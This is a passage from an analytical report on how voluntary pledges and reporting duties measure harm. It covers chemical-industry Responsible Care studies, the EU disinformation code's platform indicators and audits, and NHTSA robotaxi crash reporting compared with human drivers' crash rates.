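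The inventory does not record how much a plant produces, so King and Lenox could not adjust releases for output. Instead, they measured plant size by the number of employees, which they took from a commercial database. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given workforce would normally release, then scored each plant by the difference between its actual and predicted releases. This keeps a large plant from scoring badly merely because it is large, though two plants with equal workforces can still have very different output.

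Accident records come from another agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). During the years studied, employers had to report within eight hours any work accident that killed someone or hospitalized at least three employees. These records are close to a harm metric in the strict sense, but the reporting threshold is high and the events are rare.

### Who joins a pledge

If members of a pledge pollute more than non-members, the pledge may have made them careless, or companies with a pollution problem may have been keener to join. Companies decide whether to join, and their reasons may also affect how much they pollute. This problem, called *self-selection*, can bias a comparison in either direction. If mainly careful companies join, the pledge gets credit for care they would have taken anyway.

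Self-selection was certainly at work in Responsible Care. When the programme began, according to King and Lenox, its members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than was usual for their branch of the industry. (To measure how well known a company was, the researchers asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands.)

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared how much companies improved from one year to the next. After adjusting for differences such as size and initial pollution, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They then ran a *fixed-effects* comparison, which essentially compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and so removes any difference between companies that stays constant over time. The estimated effect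 of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Few companies changed status, which limited what this test could detect. The programme had 130 members among the companies studied in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox reasonably concluded that they had found no evidence of a benefit, and were cautious about claiming harm.

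Toxicity-weighted releases from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their previous pace. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for an *instrument*, a factor that influences whether a company joins but has no other effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana is more likely to be owned by a member. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant releases. Comparing plants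 whose owners faced more or less of this pressure elsewhere gives an estimate of the programme's effect that does not depend on the owners' private motives.

The final version of their analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 15.9 per cent higher at members' plants than at comparable plants of non-members, and pollution relative to plant size was 15.1 per cent higher. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline.

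That number deserves some caution. The instrument works only if companies applied little of what they learned in one state, such as New Jersey, to their plants in another, such as Louisiana, and this had to be assumed. The estimate also changed considerably from an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and found no average difference in most versions of the analysis and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in some. In that draft's unadjusted data, members did better. Their air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year during the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. Members started out dirtier and probably had easier cuts to make, so an adjustment is justified, but the conclusion that the programme raised pollution depends entirely on it. The failure to find any reduction is more secure, because two research teams found none using different methods.

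King and Lenox attribute the pledge's small effect on pollution to its lack of penalties. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators police one another. The institute has twice given its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the chemical industry, membership may have reduced official scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

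### Fewer accidents, at least early on

The results for accidents are more favourable to the programme. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a self-regulation scheme modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran were the first to test whether such schemes prevent accidents, using data on 304 accidents at chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

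After correcting for self-selection, the researchers estimated that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. At an average of $26 million in property damage per accident, that would save about $800 million a year. Without the correction, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12.

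| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Rate |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, observed | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, observed | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, modelled with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, modelled without the programme | 4.31 |

The argument depends entirely on the last row, which nobody can observe. It implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. Some gap is plausible, because members tended to run larger plants in dirtier branches of the industry. When the same researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, worth about $180 million a year. Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data, while the larger estimate also relies on an instrumental variable to correct for hidden ones.

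The instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", a legal category with strict technical standards. The argument is that a company that must cut these pollutants anyway can join a pollution pledge at little extra cost, and that cutting them does not make an explosion or a fall less likely. In the researchers' data, companies with a higher share were more likely to join. Li and colleagues, using the same measure for 1995 to 2010, expected a higher share to discourage joining and found no significant link either way. Their study covered a later period and a different set of plants, so it does not refute the earlier work. It does make the 69 per cent figure hard to rely on, particularly since the main estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. The effect on fatal accidents alone was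 not significant even at that level.

Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the later years and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Perhaps the programme helped mainly at the start, or the rest of the industry caught up.

If the early benefit was real, there is a sensible explanation for why the pledge reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident costs the company money, in damage and insurance, and that closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents cheaply. Cutting toxic releases often requires new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from it, because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals. On this account, a conduct pledge helps a company do what is already in its interest. Such a pledge can help when managers have neglected a problem, but this gives little reason to expect results where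 safety is expensive and outsiders bear the harm.

### What certification changed

Certification became compulsory for members in 2005, which allowed a cleaner test. Researchers could compare the change at members' plants after that date with the change at other plants over the same years, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If both groups improved equally, the cause was probably something they shared, such as new technology or regulation. Any extra change among members is the estimated effect of certification.

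In May 2013, a draft paper by Vidovic and colleagues reported that certification had led to a significant fall in members' emissions, but their December draft described the average effect as statistically insignificant. In May 2014, Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on both drafts, still cited the fall in emissions as a reason not to give up on certification. The published version of the paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions under a variety of models.

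The December draft shows how fragile the finding was. Members' emissions fell by more than non-members' when measured in pounds, but at the same rate when measured in percentages. Both can be true because members' plants polluted much more, releasing an average of about 164,000 pounds a year into the air in the accident study's data, against 67,000 at other plants. If every plant had cut its emissions by 20 per cent, emissions would have fallen by about 33,000 pounds at the average member's plant and 13,000 at the average non-member's. A researcher counting pounds would then wrongly credit certification with the difference of about 20,000 pounds. The effect in pounds also faded when the researchers let it vary from year to year, apart from a hint of improvement towards 2010.

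Li and colleagues' accident data covered 1,460 plants belonging to 956 companies from 1995 to 2010. The 21,741 yearly observations included only 150 accidents.

| | Members' plants (445) | Other plants (1,015) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, 1995–2004 | 32 | 59 |
| Accidents, 2005–2010 | 23 | 36 |
| Yearly rate per 100 plants, 1995–2004 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Yearly rate per 100 plants, 2005–2010 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

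The rates are approximate because some plants entered the data after 1995. The rate rose by 0.14 at members' plants and by 0.01 elsewhere, so the simplest difference-in-differences estimate is that certification added 0.13 accidents per 100 plants a year. With controls for inspections, fines and lasting differences between plants, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.09, far too small to distinguish from zero. The overall effect remained insignificant under two corrections for self-selection, one of which used instrumental variables. In the published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) reached the same conclusion from a smaller sample of 10,315 observations at 1,136 plants.

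The insignificant result does not rule out an effect of certification on accidents. The standard error in the 2014 draft gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.44 fewer accidents per 100 plants to about 0.62 more. Since members had fewer than one accident per 100 plants a year before certification, it could have prevented half of them without the study detecting it. Serious events are so rare that even 16 years of data are too few to settle the question, and the same problem limits what clean records in AI testing can show. The evidence on pollution is more informative because plants have releases to report every year.

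Plants that OSHA had inspected or fined in earlier years went on to have fewer accidents. The inspections and fines probably don't explain all of this, since OSHA often inspects a plant because it has just had an accident, and a plant that has had one rare accident is unlikely to have another soon. But the pattern fits the suspicion that a regulator's penalties matter more than a certificate.

### Checking the reported releases

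All the pollution studies depend on numbers that companies reported about themselves. If members report differently from non-members, the comparison is partly about paperwork.

Some of the plants' reporting was poor. Plants also report a production ratio, this year's output divided by last year's. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should enter 0.8, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that it might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox used these ratios to estimate the size of plants in earlier years. If a plant entered 8 instead of 0.8, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten, and the plant's releases would look unusually high or low for its size.

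Honest differences in how carefully companies measure their releases are harder to deal with. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might report their releases more accurately and so look dirtier than they are. A fixed-effects comparison removes this bias if it stays constant. But if joining the programme makes a company measure better, neither fixed effects nor an instrument will remove the bias, because membership then really does raise *reported* pollution. Part of the 15.9 per cent could come from this improvement in measurement, but the studies cannot show how much.

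The remedy is to compare the reports with something the company does not control. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton tested the inventory against air-monitor readings and expected digit patterns. If the plants around a monitor report halving their releases of a chemical, its concentration in the air should fall too. It may not fall by half, since traffic and other sources may emit the same chemical and the wind may change, but a large reported cut with no change in the air is suspicious.

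The digit test uses a regularity known as Benford's law. In many sets of real measurements that range from very small to very large, the first digit is *d* with a probability of

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 per cent of the numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5 per cent start with 9. People who invent or guess figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly or favour round numbers. A set of reports that departs from the pattern deserves a closer look, although a reporting threshold or ordinary rounding can also cause a departure.

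Only the monitor test is much use for AI incidents. A company that reports 12 incidents one quarter and 15 the next provides far too few numbers, over too narrow a range, for Benford's law to apply. To use the monitor test, an auditor of the metric would need an equivalent of the air monitor, such as complaints to a regulator or alerts from the owners of systems that an agent had entered.

### Promising, certifying and publishing

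Responsible Care now includes harm metrics as well as conduct rules. According to the American Chemistry Council, its members have tracked and reported set measures for more than 20 years. These include hazardous air pollutants, greenhouse gas intensity, the number and severity of plant safety incidents, transport incidents, and workers' injuries and illnesses. In 2024 the council added more measures, including the air and water releases that companies already report to the Toxics Release Inventory. It collects the figures every year and publishes them on its website. The pledge requires this reporting, which shows that an industry can agree on common measures of harm within a voluntary programme. The council says its third-party audits confirm that members meet the programme's requirements, which is a weaker assurance than a check that each number is complete.

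The studies do not fully separate the effects of the promises, the certificates and the published figures. Those that end in 2001 come closest to isolating the promises, although members also had peer review from 1996. If members have been reporting common measures for just over 20 years, that duty began at around the same time as the certification audits, and the tests of certification after 2005 would have captured the combined effect of both. For pollution, that effect was too small to detect.

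None of these studies can measure the effect of legally mandatory publication, because members and non-members alike had to report to the inventory. That effect may have been large. Releases fell by nearly half in the inventory's first decade, and neighbours and investors can act on public figures. But regulation and technology were changing too, and plants outside the inventory left no comparable records. Responsible Care therefore does not prove whether published numbers reduce harm.

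The legal duty made it possible to test the pledge without the industry's help. When Li and colleagues asked the association which companies had been members between 2002 and 2004, it refused to say, despite repeated calls and emails. They assumed that any company on the lists for both 2001 and 2005 had stayed a member in between, and they could continue the study because the government held the accident records. King and Lenox observed that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries for lack of public data. That is still true of AI for the harms covered by the White House accord.

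## The EU disinformation code: required indicators inside a voluntary pledge

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary pledge in which online platforms promise to limit the spread of false and misleading content. Since 2022, companies that join have had to report figures from a common list, which makes this a case of pledge-mandatory reporting. Outsiders who want to judge the code depend largely on what its signatories supply or pay for, because there is no public register of disinformation comparable to the government records available to researchers studying Responsible Care.

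The code covers both *disinformation*, which people spread to deceive or for gain, and *misinformation*, which people share without meaning harm. A measure of how often users see false posts is a harm metric only in the broader sense, because exposure is closely tied to harm but is not itself an injury.

### The 2018 code

The European Commission initiated the first version of the code in 2018. According to Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, the Commission and other reviewers made similar criticisms of it: some commitments were vague, the code had no measurable objectives or performance indicators, and nobody independently verified the platforms' claims.

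The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) examined the EU's wider effort against disinformation. The auditors credited the code with getting platforms to promote authoritative sources early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but found it "unsuccessful in holding online platforms accountable for their actions", as EUbusiness reported. According to The Brussels Times' *EU watch dog calls on EU to step up its response*, the Commission accepted their recommendations, which included setting meaningful performance indicators and a procedure for validating what platforms reported. The revised code of 2022 contained many indicators but left unclear who would check them.

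### Counting what a platform did

The revised code had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. For many measures, signatories must report *service-level indicators*, numbers describing what they did to carry out the measure. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU report every six months on a common template and should break down many of the figures by country.

Meta's report for the first half of 2026 contains a typical count of action taken. The company removed 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram, 67,225 of them (1.2 per cent) for breaking its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. A harm rate would instead divide the number of misleading advertisements that people saw by all the advertisements they saw. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) points out that the removals do not show how much content the company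 missed, how long that content stayed visible or how many people it reached.

In a hypothetical example, one platform carries 1,000 misleading advertisements and removes 900, while another carries 10,000 and removes 2,000. The second reports more than twice as many removals but leaves 8,000 misleading advertisements up, compared with 100 on the first. If the second platform then improved its screening so that fewer misleading advertisements appeared, its removals might fall, and it would seem to be doing less.

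Even a figure with a proper denominator can mislead if companies calculate it differently. Under the commitment on manipulative techniques, some platforms reported fake accounts as a share of monthly active users. In the first reports under the revised code, published in early 2023, TikTok reported a share of 0.0067 per cent and Meta about 5 per cent. On a service with 100 million monthly users, those shares would equal 6,700 and about 5 million fake accounts. Mündges and Park call TikTok's number implausibly low. The gap may arise because a company can either count only the fake accounts it has caught or estimate how many exist, and the two methods produce very different numerators.

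Microsoft's figures for LinkedIn had a different fault. To measure fake followers, the company counted fake accounts that had followed at least one profile or page. A fake account that followed 500 profiles would add one to the total instead of 500.

### Estimating what users meet

Signatories of the revised code also promised *structural indicators*, meant to show whether the code reduced the spread of disinformation on each platform and across the EU. The Commission asked the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, for a proposal. In September 2022 EDMO suggested six areas to measure, including the prevalence of disinformation, its sources and its audience.

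Measuring prevalence properly requires a random sample of everything on a platform. A company with access to its own logs could draw one, but the platforms did not produce comparable figures. EDMO's (2023) timeline records that a working group failed to agree on indicators in December 2022 because the platforms' data did not allow it. The signatories then missed the code's deadline for the first indicators, which was nine months after signing. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn instead commissioned a pilot study from TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content online. EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of Structural Indicators published* later attributed the study's narrow scope to the short timeframe and the limited resources negotiated with the platforms.

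TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023) covers six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Without internal data, TrustLab built its sample through the platforms' own search boxes:

1. In each country, three analysts compiled 100 current false or misleading claims that fact-checkers or other trusted sources had contradicted, on subjects such as elections, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They added 30 new claims before each of two later rounds.
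2. For each round, TrustLab drew 40 claims per country at random and turned them into search keywords.
3. Local analysts opened new accounts, so that their browsing history would not affect the results, and searched for every keyword on every platform. They collected up to five posts per search.
4. Analysts scored each post for how dubious, checkable and harmful it was, and these scores determined whether it counted as misinformation or disinformation. More experienced colleagues reviewed every post that did, and a random tenth of those that did not.

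The three rounds took six weeks. TrustLab called its main result *discoverability*:

discoverability = false or misleading posts found ÷ all posts found

On Twitter, which became X during the study, about 460 of 1,075 search results were false or misleading, a share of 0.428. The table shows this share for each platform, along with the average engagement per post, meaning the reactions, comments and shares that the analysts could see.

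| Platform | Search results | False or misleading | Engagement per false post | Engagement per other post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 1,075 | 42.8% | 362 | 183 |
| Facebook | 1,503 | 31.3% | 558 | 761 |
| Instagram | 296 | 24.0% | 114 | 251 |
| TikTok | 1,730 | 19.9% | 7,430 | 155,221 |
| LinkedIn | 609 | 9.2% | 30 | 40 |
| YouTube | 1,777 | 8.2% | 5,719 | 5,136 |

Twitter ranked worst in all three rounds, so its position does not appear to be a chance result from one fortnight. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 40.3 to 45.3 per cent. As with AISI's test runs, the true uncertainty is probably larger, because up to five posts came from the same search.

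The ranking was less stable across countries. In Slovakia, Facebook rather than Twitter had the highest share of false or misleading search results. Half of Facebook's results there were false or misleading, compared with 19 per cent in Spain. TrustLab chose the three countries partly because it thought they were likely targets of disinformation, so their average does not represent the EU as a whole.

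Which platform looks better depends heavily on how the analyst presents the engagement figures. False posts on Twitter received almost twice as much engagement as other posts, while on TikTok they received about a twentieth as much. TikTok did far better by that ratio, but its average false post still attracted about 20 times as much engagement as Twitter's. A few very popular posts in Slovakia probably account for much of TikTok's low ratio, and Twitter's high ratio came mainly from Spain.

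Some results held when the definition changed. TrustLab also counted "disinformation actors", accounts that repeatedly posted false content and met further criteria. One possible criterion was a large following, and TrustLab lowered that threshold from 10,000 followers to 5,000 after finding that few accounts reached it. Such a change could easily alter a ranking, so TrustLab repeated the count with two other definitions, and the platforms ranked in the same order.

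### Why discoverability is not prevalence

The 43 per cent figure for Twitter is a share of the content that came up when analysts searched for subjects on which false claims were circulating, not of all content on the platform. Suppose users view 10 million posts on a platform in a day, 10,000 of those views come from such searches, and 40 per cent of those 10,000 show false content. If there were no false content elsewhere, its prevalence would be 4,000 views out of 10 million, or 0.04 per cent.

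Both numbers are useful. Someone who looks up a vaccine cares about the quality of the answers on vaccines, however much of the platform covers other topics. TrustLab defends its choice on similar grounds, citing research that people who watch extremist videos on YouTube mostly seek them out. But discoverability covers only one way of finding posts. Mündges and Park object that people commonly see content through personalised feeds, which the study did not sample. TrustLab had proposed a method for feeds, but the budget did not cover it.

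A platform could also improve its discoverability score by cleaning up its search results while its feed kept recommending the same posts. That would help people who search, but it would not serve the code's purpose of measuring the overall spread of disinformation.

The pilot ran three rounds in six weeks, too short a period to show a trend, so it provided a starting point but could not show whether the code had any effect. The same four companies or services commissioned a second study, TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), which added France. The Code of Practice on Disinformation's *Structural Indicators*, a page on the code's website, mentions several improvements to the method. These probably made the measurement better, but they also make it harder to tell whether a difference from the previous year reflects a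 change on the platforms.

### How completely platforms reported

Mündges and Park led the first comprehensive check of the large platforms' reports under the revised code, covering the 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two people independently assessed each section, and the lead authors settled disagreements. For every measure, the team recorded whether any required description or number was missing and gave an overall score from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

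| Company | Average score | Measures missing some data | Measures missing some description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Excluding Twitter, 58 per cent of the measures that called for numbers lacked at least some of them. The researchers also marked a measure as incomplete if a company left out the breakdown by country or used an unsuitable method, so the 58 per cent is not the share left blank. They acknowledge that these judgements are partly subjective. They did not systematically check whether the numbers were true, so a company could score well with complete but inaccurate data.

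The gaps were largest in some of the areas where figures would have been most useful. In the section on fake accounts and other manipulation, 94 per cent of the relevant measures had missing or unsuitable data. The section on political advertising had no gaps of this kind, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of it, saying they banned such ads. The researchers did not test whether those bans worked, but they cite earlier studies that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

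The results are mixed for a pledge without penalties. Four companies supplied complete data for roughly four in ten of the measures that required it, much more than anyone can compile from the White House accord. But outsiders could seldom compare two platforms' figures, although the common template was partly meant to allow this.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The code gained some legal force in 2025 through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission endorsed it that February as a code of conduct under the act, and yearly independent audits have applied since 1 July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Joining is still voluntary, but for a very large platform that joins, keeping the commitments now serves as a benchmark for its legal duty to reduce the risks its service creates.

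Audit results for the disinformation code are only beginning to arrive. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, audits first covered the code in their third cycle, for 2025–2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some of that year's documents were still unpublished as of 1 December 2026. The five themes they identify in the published documents do not include the disinformation code. It is therefore too early to say whether auditors consider the reported numbers reliable.

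The EU's related code on illegal hate speech shows some of the difficulties. Seven very large platforms had signed it, and auditors could already cover it in 2025. Compact found that five of them included the results in their audit reports. TikTok had not yet included its commitments, and X did not report on its commitments individually.

Auditors' standards also vary. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed eight platforms on a duty concerning the disclosure of influencers' paid posts. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, so readers can learn very little from the identical results.

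In 2026 many auditors also declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating. KPMG, which audits TikTok, did not assess the platform's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. The auditors argued that regulators had information they themselves could not see. That is a reasonable excuse for an individual auditor, but the public then gets no independent assessment in areas where regulators already suspect a problem. This could affect the disinformation code, because in 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over deceptive advertisements and disinformation campaigns, among other things. If an auditor declines to assess those subjects while a case is open, the code's figures on them may go unchecked.

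Auditors check each year whether a platform kept its commitments. Since reporting is one of them, an auditor may look at the figures, but checking that a platform filed a removal count is much easier than finding the misleading posts it never removed. Measure 1.5 of the code is closer to an audit of the metrics, because it has platforms give independent auditors access to confirm the accuracy of their reporting on disinformation and advertising revenue. TikTok states in its March 2026 report that it did not subscribe to that measure.

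### Leaving, wholly or in part

Twitter left the code in May 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, while TrustLab's pilot was under way. TrustLab kept the platform in the study and published the results in September, when Twitter came out worst. The evidence does not establish that Twitter left to avoid an embarrassing measurement. Its report at the start of the year already contained many empty sections and text apparently copied from its website, so the company had probably lost interest in the whole pledge, including measurement.

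Twitter's departure still distorts any average across the remaining signatories. About 22 per cent of the search results in TrustLab's pooled sample were false or misleading, compared with about 18 per cent when Twitter is excluded. A pledge's organisers who reported only the members' average could therefore have announced a fall of almost a fifth even if no false posts had been removed. To avoid this, they would have to compare the same companies over time or, as TrustLab did, keep measuring those that leave.

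A platform can also drop individual commitments and remain a signatory. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, counts 43 commitments in the 2025 version and notes that the audit covers those a platform has undertaken. A platform that drops a demanding commitment is therefore no longer audited on it. TikTok's list of the measures it accepts dates from January 2025, a month before the Commission endorsed the code. The timing suggests that legal consequences may make platforms more selective, but it does not prove that they caused TikTok's choices.

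In *Report September 2025* (2025), European fact-checkers complain that platforms have unsubscribed from key commitments. They also object that Google announced it would end a feature showing fact-checks in its search results without, as far as they know, telling the code's permanent task force. These partial withdrawals attract less attention than X's exit but may damage the data more, because a reader who sees that a platform is still a signatory may not notice which figures are missing.

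A platform that leaves the code is still bound by the DSA. The law requires X to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, and in 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against the company over its measures against manipulation, among other matters. But these legal duties do not replace the code's common indicators. Scott and Jahangir found that several platforms had changed how they score risks in their DSA reports, making it hard to compare one year with the next.

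A regulator that can demand specific figures can close that gap. In February 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to supply statistics on removed posts and blocked accounts, and on how many users, including children, had encountered harmful material. According to The Insider's *Meta, TikTok и X проиграли суд в Великобритании*, a Russian-language report citing Reuters, the companies challenged the demand in court. TikTok said it would have to gather three years of moderation data, and X said the work would take months and cost millions of pounds. London's High Court rejected the challenge in October because the companies had not convincingly shown that the burden was excessive. X could leave the EU's code at will, but under British law it faces fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

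## Robotaxi crash reports: a legal duty and a rate per mile

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Researchers can turn these crash counts into a rate only if they know how far the cars drove, and NHTSA does not collect mileage. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its crash rate, which is probably the best-measured harm rate for any AI system, therefore depends on both a legal duty and the company's choice to publish.

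### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving within set limits, such as one city's streets. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the order names 106 manufacturers, developers and operators. Private drivers have no duties under the order. A crash qualifies only if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before impact.

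| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
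| Smaller damage when another vehicle hits the automated car | No report | No report |

These rules date from an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Previously, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold; the old order had covered all crashes involving an automated driving system, even minor ones. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive no better.

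A smaller change is that companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. This saves paperwork, but a month without crashes now looks the same as a month in which a company failed to report its crashes.

The duty begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint, but the company does not have to look for crashes. NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The law therefore does not solve the detection problem that affects every incident count.

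### The 2026 renewal

Federal agencies need permission from the White House budget office to collect information from companies, and in March 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on renewing the order for three years. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported the renewal but asked for changes.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, proposed that NHTSA close the gap around "notice" by giving companies that can monitor their cars a duty to find their crashes. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford already had a programme collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed it to transmit crash data. The company learned of one crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports also objected that companies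 can declare their descriptions of crashes confidential and black them out.

In its comment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research organisation that car insurers fund, proposed that every company report its fleet's mileage each month, by location. This would supply the missing data needed to calculate crashes per mile. IIHS also wanted one up-to-date record per crash and a ban on blacking out entire descriptions.

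The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to renewing the order in its current form. It wanted to end Level 2 reporting, shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, and exempt automated-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. It also complained, correctly, that the data lack context because nobody adjusts them for the number of vehicles or miles, but its recommended changes did not include reporting the miles.

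In May, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged and submit it to the budget office, so companies still do not have to report mileage. NHTSA described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden. The agency can still request mileage in an individual investigation. It also declined to require near-miss reports or independent verification of companies' reports, although it compares those reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

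NHTSA's position is reasonable for finding defects, because one detailed report of a car doing something dangerous may be enough to start an investigation. The argument about burden is weaker for robotaxis. NHTSA expects the whole industry to file 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours, at a total labour cost of roughly $2.4 million. The carmakers call this an underestimate because they must screen many more crashes than they report. But they are screening crashes, mostly of privately owned cars. A robotaxi operator controls its fleet and presumably knows how many miles it has driven.

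NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate entry in the government's rulemaking agenda, OMB's *View Rule*, describes a plan to identify metrics to "predict and to track safety outcomes" of automated driving. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes AV STEP, a voluntary programme for companies that NHTSA had proposed. The agency withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

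### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The insurers' institute had found gaps in the order's data when it tried to use them to compare robotaxis with human drivers in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The main obstacle was that robotaxi companies had to report almost every contact, while human drivers often report nothing. To deal with this, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash.

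1. They took all reports on driverless-capable vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, 1,692 records in total. After they removed updates and duplicates, 977 incidents remained. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, had each reported every Cruise crash.
2. They excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving the car, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description. That left 736.
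3. For each of these, they asked: "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police"? They ignored the costly sensors that a light knock can break, and the famous company name on the door. An open airbag always counted as yes. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.
4. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To avoid favouring the robotaxis, they kept the maybes, which gave 159 crashes, or 22 per cent.
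5. Of these, 105 involved cars with no human driver on board, 64 of them Waymo's and 41 Cruise's. Only Waymo had published the miles needed for a rate, so the comparison with human drivers used its 64 crashes alone.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver. The human crash rates are based on police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration, for the same urban areas and years. They exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The rates below are per million miles.

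| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo rate, injury crashes | Human rate, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

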